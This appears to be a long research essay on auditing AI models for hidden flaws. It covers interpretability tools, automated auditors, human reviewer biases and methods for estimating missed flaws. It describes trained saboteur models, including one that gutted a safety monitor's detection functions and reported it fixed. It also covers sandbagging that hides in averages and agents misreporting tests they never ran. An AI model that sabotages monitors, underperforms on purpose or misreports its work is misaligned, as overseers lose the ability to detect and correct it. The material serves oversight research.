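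Noisy tools also draw agents away from methods that were working. One tool supplied summaries of 50 automated test conversations, most of which concerned high-stakes sabotage. In runs where agents read the summaries, they questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Their overall success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. The tool helped with some behaviours, such as a habit of deferring to mistaken users, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But agents with the summaries found an attachment to animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them.

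Checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with one. A judge told in advance that the model cheats on tests will recognise the programming feature as evidence, but an agent has to pick that explanation from a very large number of possibilities. The feature rankings from the human game have the same limitation.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the Claude models Anthropic released during 2026, and a stronger agent might use the same evidence better. The researchers expect tool design to matter less as agents improve. The results are therefore better evidence of how tools can fail than of how often a current agent would succeed.

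### Findings lost in averages and summaries

An agent can produce strong evidence that is lost before it reaches a person. This happened in an experiment in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which tested a shortened version of the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. The experiment used transcripts of the models' behaviour, not their internal features.

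The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and added two versions that were not saboteurs. An automated auditor then talked with the models, playing the users and simulating the models' tools. This produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A language model scored and summarised each transcript, and the software combined the results into average scores and an overall report for each model.

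Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all of them correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

Two hours allows about 3.4 seconds per transcript, so he could not have read them all. He found most of the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour. In one, a user asked the model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model changed the monitor's detection functions so that they found nothing, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

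The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. For the other two, the overall reports did not mention sabotage, and the averages were similar to those of the harmless models. The scores and summaries for individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but software lost that evidence when it combined them.

Simple arithmetic shows how an average can hide it. Suppose a model sabotages a share $p$ of its tasks, and that those transcripts score $s_{\mathrm{bad}}$ when its other transcripts average $s_{\mathrm{usual}}$. Sabotage then raises the model's average score by

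$$\Delta \bar{s} = p\,(s_{\mathrm{bad}} - s_{\mathrm{usual}})$$

If 1% of transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only from 2 to 2.07. Small differences in ordinary bad behaviour between two models would easily hide that increase. But if the model has 420 transcripts, about four score 9, and a person who sorts by score sees them at once.

Ordinary bad behaviour was unusually common in this experiment. Even the two harmless models behaved worse than the public version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with that version. But a developer cannot count on having such a clean comparison for a new model.

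The human auditor also had an easier task than he might in practice, because the saboteurs did not try to hide what they were doing, and some stated their intentions outright. If a model deliberately did slightly poor work, there might be no single transcript worth reading, and an auditor would need the averages. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents do that kind of statistical investigation effectively.

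A ranking rule that averages a feature's activity over many prompts can cause the same loss. Anthropic's training monitor avoids this by using each feature's highest value in a transcript. Anthropic has released a version of its automated auditor for other researchers, and recommends combining the auditor's scores with careful reading of the transcripts.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* examined natural behaviour in ordinary models, using mostly real user conversations. An AI agent looked for unexpected answers, then edited the prompt in different ways to find out what caused them.

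In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked what range of numbers a short function could return, and 26 of its 30 answers were wrong. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers had the mistake. The model had described the range suggested by the original names instead of working through the arithmetic.

The researchers turned these experiments into a test of interpretability tools. A second agent received a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. An edit counted as having an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also make up to five calls to one tool. An agent with the SAE tool could choose 32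 tokens per call and see labels for the 15 most active features at each token, for a total of up to 2,400 labels over five calls.

The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to conversations with Gemma. The score is the chance that an agent gives a higher probability to an edit that has an effect than to one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Agent | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
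|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any agent's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. More calls and more tokens per call did not help. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better instructions and settings for the tools did not help either.

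The agents sometimes changed their answers in response to what the tools returned. With the SAE tool, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer for 13% of the edits that had an effect and 8% of those that did not. Most of these changes were towards predicting no effect, which corrected some answers and made others wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The researchers suggest that planted behaviours make the tools look better because narrow training leaves concepts active in a model that have nothing to do with the prompt, so an agent can search for whatever does not belong. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. The agent can already see that detail, so a tool that reports it adds nothing. The agent needs evidence that the detail caused the behaviour. The researchers searched the autoencoder's descriptions for statements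 of such a causal link and found them for only three of the 479 effective edits they checked.

They also questioned whether the tools are needed to suggest explanations. They gave older Claude models a description of the behaviour in each of the four examples that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published, without its cause. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the cause that the autoencoder had pointed to within their first three guesses. But someone had to notice and describe each behaviour first, which is the harder part of searching a model for unknown flaws.

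The test leaves out some of the situations where features should be most useful. The agents could not steer, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Every behaviour appeared in at least 30% of answers, and every cause could be changed by editing the prompt. The results are therefore little evidence about rare triggers or motives the model never writes down. They do suggest that success on planted flaws is not enough to show that a tool will work on natural ones.

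### What people still have to read

Agents can take over much of the page-by-page reading. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares explanations of SAE features from different sources. An agent's explanations scored 82%, about the same as the 84% for EleutherAI's standard labelling method, which takes far less effort. Interpretability researchers who could test prompts and steer the model scored 58%. The post treats these results as weak evidence that the quality of the features limits the scores more than the explanation method does. Automated scoring may also favour explanations written by a machine, but the results still give no reason to reserve routine labelling for people.

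In an audit, though, a person also has to read the agent's output. An agent succeeds in *AuditBench* if one of its ten predictions is right. If each successful list contained exactly one correct prediction, about one prediction in 17 would be correct with the best tool and one in 28 with chat alone. Sixteen runs on a single model would produce 160 predictions. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 27 hours to check them, enough time to read 1,600 feature pages. Software could merge the duplicates, but it could also lose a correct prediction, as pooling did with other findings.

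Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the agent lost nothing by always making ten predictions. On a sound model, all ten predictions in each run would be wrong, and someone would have to rule them out. Another of Anthropic's agents, from July 2025, found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations at once, but it left a person with a large set of potentially concerning transcripts to review.

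Some of this checking needs very little human attention. *AuditBench* used a language model to scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviour that the researchers had not planted. Software then generated about 17,000 new answers to try to reproduce the flagged behaviour. The only problem that recurred reliably was that some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers traced this to a mistake in their training data, corrected it and retrained the models. Because software had ruled out the other suspicions, people could concentrate on this fault.

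Anyone with access to a model can check an agent's claim about what the model does by running it again. This does not work for a claim that the model was hiding a motive, or that a particular feature reflects one. A person then has to judge the agent's evidence and reasoning, which may be wrong. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that the bottleneck moved in 2025 from having agents run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. In some cases, agents reported that they had tested a component by removing it when their code showed they had not, which a reviewer could not have known from the report alone.

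## How reviewers behave when most alerts are false

Most of the output an auditor checks from a filter or an AI agent will be wrong. With the best tool in the largest test of investigator agents, only about one prediction in 17 was right, and a filter that looks for rare events can do much worse. Doctors, security analysts and radiologists have worked in similar conditions for decades, and researchers have measured the effects on their judgement. These reviewers dismiss alerts, miss rare targets, follow wrong advice from machines, and overlook a second problem after finding the first. These effects have different causes, and some are more likely than others to occur when a person reads features.

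### Alert fatigue in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug through a hospital's computer system, the software shows an alert if it detects an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose. The doctor can usually override it. In *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across the 23 studies they reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020).

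These figures alone don't prove alert fatigue, the decline in people's response to alerts after many that proved false or unimportant, although people often cite them as proof. An override can be the right decision, for example when the patient has already taken the drug safely, so we can't tell from the override rate alone how many overrides are mistakes. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. But some overrides do look like mistakes. The earlier review includes a study in which doctors overrode 48% of correct warnings about doses for patients with kidney problems.

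Evidence of alert fatigue has to show that people respond less as alerts multiply. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for this in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

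The researchers compared two explanations. One was overload, in which people have too many alerts to sort through at once. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it.

The results supported the idea that overload leads clinicians to accept fewer reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that each additional reminder per visit made a clinician 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

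The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to clinical-trial recruitment alerts fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their study was observational, so clinicians who received many reminders may have differed from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

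The hospital override rates are a poor predictor of how many features an auditor would wrongly dismiss. A drug alert interrupts a doctor who is trying to do something else, while reading flagged features is the auditor's main task. An audit also lasts only days or weeks, which leaves less time for desensitisation.

The finding about repetition is more likely to carry over, because auditors see much the same thing many times when features are split or recur across transcripts. Software could group these repeats before anyone reads them, and could also leave out low-priority items altogether. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the prescription 97% of the time, warnings 54% and reminders 1%, though reminders made up 42% of all alerts. The levels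 covered different kinds of error, so attention does not explain the whole gap.

None of the auditing games or user studies of feature tools described earlier measured readers' fatigue. Researchers could measure it by giving readers a shuffled set of pages with known answers and comparing their accuracy at the start and end of a session.

### Security analysts and harmless alarms

Security analysts resemble feature auditors because their job is to judge alarms. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer network for attacks. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's impression, not a measured rate: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". One survey respondent reported finding a real threat in one of every 100 alerts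 investigated, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts in every 200.

Most of the alarms that analysts described as false were what one of them called "benign triggers". The software had correctly detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale triggered an alarm. The analysts could not turn the alarm off because it might also catch a real attack.

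Feature auditors face the same problem when a deception feature is active while a model summarises a spy novel. The feature is working properly, and making it more accurate would not prevent the alarm. The auditor has to know what the model was doing. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they similarly relied on knowing what was normal on a particular network. An auditor given a list of suspicious features without the transcripts that activated them would lack the information they most need.

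Frequent false alarms may also have contributed to the retailer Target's failure to prevent the theft of its customers' card data in 2013. Newly installed software detected the attackers' malware before the theft, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the new tool.

### Why people miss rare targets

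People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they are paying attention. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, their participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened.

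Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two possible reasons for the misses. Let $H$ be the share of targets a person reports and $F$ the share of harmless items they wrongly report. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person can tell targets from harmless items. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence they want before reporting a target.

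Suppose a reader misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms on 7% of harmless items. Their sensitivity is 2.95 and their criterion is 0. If they become more reluctant to report targets but can still recognise them as well as before, their sensitivity stays the same and their criterion rises. When their misses reach 30%, their criterion is 0.95 and their false alarms have fallen to about 0.8%.

Experiments mostly show that when targets are rare, people become more inclined to answer that no target is present. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a strong shift in this criterion, but no significant change in sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. The shift was not significantly smaller for radiologists and security officers than for novices, so an auditor's expertise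 may not offer much protection.

The true shift may be smaller than the average in the meta-analysis, because small studies tended to report larger effects. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

Reluctance to report a target reduces false alarms. If five of 500 feature pages were relevant, the reader in the example would find 4.7 of them on average before the shift and 3.5 after it, but false alarms would fall from about 35 to four. That would be a sensible trade in many jobs, but in an audit, missing one feature that reveals a flaw is usually worse than investigating 30 harmless ones, so auditors should have explicit instructions to report weak suspicions.

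### Opening every page is not enough

Much of the research on rare targets uses images that people can take in without moving anything, but a feature auditor has to open pages and scroll through texts. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to the auditor's. Participants rotated virtual cubes on a screen to look for a letter T among Ls on the cubes' faces. A T was present in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other.

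The researchers expected the group with rare targets to give up sooner and leave more faces unseen. Two experiments, each with about 50 people, found strong evidence against this. Both groups searched equally thoroughly when there was no target, but the group with rare targets still missed more of them. So an audit log showing that a reviewer opened all 500 pages doesn't guarantee that they noticed what was on them.

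Reviewers may miss rare targets because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and linked the misses to such lapses. Auditors who work in short bursts might have fewer lapses than someone who screens bags for hours, but participants in the cube experiments worked for only about 45 minutes and still missed rare targets.

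### Judging without finding out the answer

In many experiments, participants learn after each image whether they were right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was significantly larger with feedback than without. In two of the studies they discuss, one on spotting road hazards and one on identifying diseased blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback.

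The usual laboratory figures may exaggerate how cautious auditors would become, because auditors seldom find out whether a feature they dismissed was important. But the lack of feedback does not remove the problem, which also appeared in the cube experiments, where participants received no feedback after their practice trials.

Without feedback, people may also do the opposite and broaden the category they are looking for. In some experiments, participants sorted items that varied gradually between two categories. As clear members of one category became rarer, participants began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

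Auditors' standards may be especially likely to drift because no sharp line separates an ordinary feature from a concerning one. A person who has read 300 harmless pages may start to see danger in mildly odd ones. A simple check would be to show the same reader some pages both early and late in the session, without telling them, and see whether their verdicts change in a consistent direction.

### Planting known targets

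Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, only one of which increased detection of rare targets. That attempt interrupted the search with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback, but it also produced more false alarms.

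In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. Participants searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Mixing in 50 displays with known targets raised that share to 25%. People then found more of the real targets, and false alarms remained rare. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and notifies the screener afterwards.

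But the improvement depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, participants searched for both Ts and Os, and their detection of each letter improved in line with how often that letter was planted. Eye tracking suggested that the planted targets made people look towards similar items, without making them inspect more items overall.

In a feature audit, researchers could plant feature pages from model organisms with known flaws. If most of the planted pages concerned cheating on tests, the auditor might get better at noticing that but not at noticing a secret trigger phrase. The planted pages would need to cover many kinds of flaw, and even then might not resemble the flaw in the model being audited. The auditor should also be told that some pages are planted and, afterwards, which ones, so that those pages do not end up in the findings.

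### Following a machine's advice

A feature's label and its high rank in a list both suggest what an auditor should think of it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such suggestions despite evidence against them. It causes people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

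*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the first kind of error in mammography. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
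|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Sánchez notes that the system was simulated, that it made far more errors than real ones do, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. We can therefore infer little about routine screening from the percentages. But a 30% error rate may be realistic for feature labels. In He and colleagues' test, people given only a default label were barely better than chance at telling activating texts from similar ones.

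Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it raises the concern that when software highlights some features on a list, auditors may look less carefully at the rest.

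Unlike radiologists, who cannot change an image to check their reading of it, auditors can test a feature on new text or steer the model with it. But these checks take time, and an auditor has to doubt the label before running them.

Teaching people about AI's weaknesses may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

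In another experiment, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A second auditor should therefore judge a feature before learning what the first one thought.

Relying on software may also weaken skills that people need when it fails. In four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same months could explain the fall. If the effect is real, it would matter for feature auditing, where few experts can check what the software has left out. They could stay in practice by regularly reading some features without labels or rankings.

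### Overlooking a second problem

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss another, an effect known as satisfaction of search. In 2014 the radiologists Young Kim and Liem Mansfield classified more than 1,200 errors behind delayed diagnoses and attributed 22% of them to this effect. That figure depends on how they later judged why a colleague had missed something.

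Radiologists who find one abnormality sometimes miss a second, an error called "satisfaction of search". Sometimes they stop looking after the first, but eye-tracking studies have also found radiologists who kept searching and looked directly at the second abnormality without recognising it. The first find may use up some of their attention, or lead them to look for more of the same.

Auditors could easily miss a second flaw after finding the first, and the existing auditing games would not reveal this mistake. The hidden-objective game and the tests in *AuditBench* reward finding one flaw quickly and have no second planted flaw.

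An ordinary model could have several unrelated flaws. After a striking discovery, an audit team would spend most of its remaining time following it up, as Team 2 did when it went from one feature to the next. Someone else should finish reading the original list, ideally without knowing what the team has found. An auditing game with two unrelated flaws in the same model would show how often auditors miss the second one.

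### The same alerts at a better moment

Changing when people see an alert can matter more than changing the alert. In 2019 Dino Distefano and colleagues described how Facebook introduced static analysis, software that looks for faults in code without running it. At first the team ran it overnight and assigned each fault to the developer best placed to fix it. Developers fixed almost none of the reported faults, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false.

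They then had the same software comment on new code while engineers were submitting it for review, and the engineers fixed more than 70% of the faults. The code was still fresh in their minds, and it was clear who should make the correction. This was not a controlled experiment, and the first attempt involved only 20 to 30 faults, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff typically dismissed alerts quickly when they were unrelated to what they were doing. One interviewee described opening a patient's record "with a very specific goal" and not wanting to deal with an unrelated request at that moment.

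A list of suspicious features that arrives just before a model's release resembles Facebook's overnight reports, because the people who chose the training data may have moved on to other work and fixing a fault could delay the release. Monitoring during training, as Anthropic does, is closer to code review if a warning reaches the person who made the latest change while they can still reverse it. Auditors who only have access to the finished model cannot monitor training.

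An item's position in a list also affects how people treat it. Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked search engine users' eye movements and clicks, and reported in 2005 that users strongly favoured the first result. When the researchers secretly swapped the first two results, users still clicked more often on whichever was on top. They seemed to rely on the ranking as well as on their own reading of the summaries.

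Rank may influence an auditor less than it influences a person using a search engine, because the auditor means to read about hundreds of features, while the searcher wants one good answer. But an auditor who knows the ranking could still take the third feature more seriously than the 300th just because of its rank, and will probably be more tired by the 300th. Software could shuffle the top 500 features and hide their scores, but an auditor who had to stop early would then benefit less from the ranking. Two auditors could instead read about the same features in different orders, so that fatigue would affect different features for each.

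### A screening programme where triage worked

People and software can share this kind of work successfully. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the readers detect cancers.

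Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's latest results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

| Outcome | Screening with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
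| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The third row matters most for safety because it counts cancers that screening did not detect but that were found before the next appointment or within two years. The lower figure in the AI group could be due to chance, but the trial met its target of showing that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

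The result does not support the triage a feature audit needs. In MASAI, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software only decided which ones would get a second reading. An auditor who reads 500 of a million features leaves 99.95% of them unread by any human. Developers of screening software can also train and test it on confirmed cancers, while nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed flaws in ordinary models. Missed cancers often cause symptoms later, which let the researchers count many of them. A flaw that an auditor misses may never become apparent, or nobody may trace it back to the feature that could have revealed it.

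Auditors could copy MASAI more directly once a ranking rule has produced a list of features short enough to read. One person would read every feature on the list, and software would send the ambiguous ones to a second reader. Kim and colleagues' results with three experts also favour this division of work.

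## Estimating what was missed among unread features

An auditor who has read 500 of a million features can still learn something about the other 999,500. Lawyers, airport security staff and software inspectors also need to know how much a search has missed, and auditors can borrow their methods. Some of what a model represents may have no feature in the dictionary, which is a separate problem.

### Sampling the unread features

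In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for those relevant to the case. Software picks out the likely ones, and lawyers set the rest aside unread. They then check the unread documents with an elusion test, in which they read a random sample and count how many are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant.

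The same test works on features. If a random sample of $n$ unread features contains nothing relevant, the 95% upper bound is the share $p$ of relevant features at which such a result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an auditor samples 300 unread features at random and none matters, the 95% upper bound on the share that matter is about 1%. Among a million unread features, as many as 10,000 could therefore still matter.

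| Unread features sampled, none relevant | Reading time at one minute each | Relevant features that could remain in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 hours | about 10,000 |
| 2,399 | 40 hours | about 1,250 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 98 |
| 259,000 | 2.4 working years | 9 |

To rule out even ten relevant features, the auditor would have to read about a quarter of the dictionary. The figure of 2,399 comes from legal practice, where it became what *Heuristic Stopping Rules* calls an "odd fixation". A sample of that size estimates elusion to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that such margins are just a roundabout way of stating the sample size. A two-point margin is also far too wide for features, since ten relevant features in a million is 0.001%.

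Lawyers learn much more from the same 300 pages because relevant documents are common. If a team has found 100,000 relevant documents in a million, and at most 1% of the other 900,000 are relevant, it has missed no more than 9,000, so its recall is at least 92%. For an auditor who has found ten relevant features in a million, the same 1% limit is compatible with any recall from 0.1% to 100%.

If the reader recognises only half of the relevant features in the sample, the bound doubles to 2%, or 20,000 features. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as relevant or irrelevant. In a feature audit, a second person could reread some of the pages that the first dismissed.

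*Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (Roitblat, 2022) reports that, in modelling and two sets of documents, the documents a search missed were unlikely to contain a topic absent from those it found, even at moderate recall. Similarly, an audit with moderate recall would probably find at least one feature of a flaw that involves many, but it would be more likely to miss a flaw that involves only one.

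An auditor can use reading time better by dividing the unread features into groups, or strata, and sampling each separately. Suppose that 10,000 unread features rank just below the cut-off and 990,000 rank far below it. If the auditor reads 300 features from the smaller group and finds none relevant, at most about 100 relevant ones remain there. If the auditor reads 2,600 and finds none, fewer than ten remain. In the larger group, as many as about 9,900 relevant features could remain after 300 reads that found none.

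When a sample does contain relevant features, the auditor scales each group's count up to the size of the group:

$$\hat K = \sum_g N_g \, \frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of unread features in group $g$, $n_g$ is the number sampled and $k_g$ is the number of sampled features that mattered. If three of 300 features sampled from the smaller group mattered, the estimate for that whole group would be about 100, and the auditor should read further down the list.

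This helps only to the extent that the ranking rule places flawed features high, because the auditor knows least about the low-ranked ones. The auditor could also put features that are rarely active or poorly labeled in their own strata, so that some of them are sure to be read. Sampling can rule out a flaw that affects a substantial part of the dictionary, but no practical sample can rule out one that affects only a handful of features. Reading 3,000 random pages, which takes 50 hours, would be enough to rule out a flaw that affects a thousandth of the dictionary.

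### Planting flaws to measure recall

Sampling works poorly for rare features because the auditor has to come across one by chance. A developer can avoid this by planting a known number of flaws and checking how many the auditor finds. Airports do something similar with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays and records whether the screener reacts. This lets them estimate how often screeners would miss a real bomb, even though real bombs almost never appear.

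The test measures different things depending on where the developer plants the flaws. Adding pages from flawed models to a reading list tests only the reader. Mixing whole flawed models with sound ones also tests the dictionary, the prompts, the ranking rule and any AI agents involved. An audit needs this wider test, because a reader who recognises every planted page may still never reach a page showing a real flaw if it ranks 50,000th. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* likewise treats recall as a property of the overall effort, whatever mix of people and software it uses.

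A team that finds 12 of 20 planted flaws has an estimated recall of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. At that recall, an audit would miss a real flaw 40% of the time, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model is sound. To show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%, a team could plant 59 flaws and would have to find them all. At three days per flaw, the time allowed in the hidden-objective game, the test would take 177 working days.

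Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a detection rate from their sandbagging game because they had only one auditing team and could not repeat the game. They thought AI agents might eventually provide such estimates, but judged in December 2025 that people were still better at detection.

Recall on planted flaws is informative only if the planted flaws resemble real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the airport test. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large, representative library of threats and pooling enough results for statistical analysis.

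*Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, proposed comparing screeners' performance on projected images and on real threat items. Feature auditors have few confirmed real flaws for such a comparison. But a developer could keep copies of models whose accidental faults it has since traced, such as the early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian, and give them to a new team to audit.

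The way a developer plants a flaw can also change how easy it is to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an AI agent to audit 163 models trained to have biases in clinical tasks. One tool revealed less about gender-biased models that had kept more of their original chat quality (a correlation of −0.40), and more about racially biased models that were more accurate at their task (+0.49). A developer's choice of how to build the test models could therefore raise or lower the recall figure.

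Scoring rules also affect measured recall. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI systems that check code, results and data, found that recall depended partly on how severe a finding had to be before it counted, a threshold that audits rarely report. A lenient scorer might also accept a vague remark as a discovery. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) checked for this. The researchers seeded 47 design documents with defects, then asked AI judges whether each review had reported particular defects. They included six sham defects per document in the judges' lists to measure how often the judges credited reviews with finding defects that did not exist.

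### Comparing two independent auditors

A planted test covers only the kinds of flaw the developer thought of, while comparing two auditors' findings uses the real features they found. This comparison is called capture-recapture and comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many reappear in a second catch. Software inspectors have long used it to estimate how many defects remain in a program, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes.

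Suppose one auditor finds 12 relevant features and another finds 9, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the first one's 12, so the second auditor's recall is about 50%. If those 9 features are half of the total, the total is 18:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 9}{6} = 18$$

Together, the two auditors found 15 different features, so about three remain unseen. This is a rough guess because the numbers are so small. The Chapman estimate, a common correction, gives a total of 17.6 with an approximate 95% upper limit of 22, so zero to seven features could remain.

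The formula assumes that a feature found by one auditor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two auditors who work from the same ranking violate this assumption. Suppose that 40 features matter and that 20 of them are in the top 500, which is all that either auditor reads. If each recognises 60% of those 20, each finds 12, and they have about seven in common. The formula gives a total of 20, which is correct for the top 500 but omits the 20 features that matter further down.

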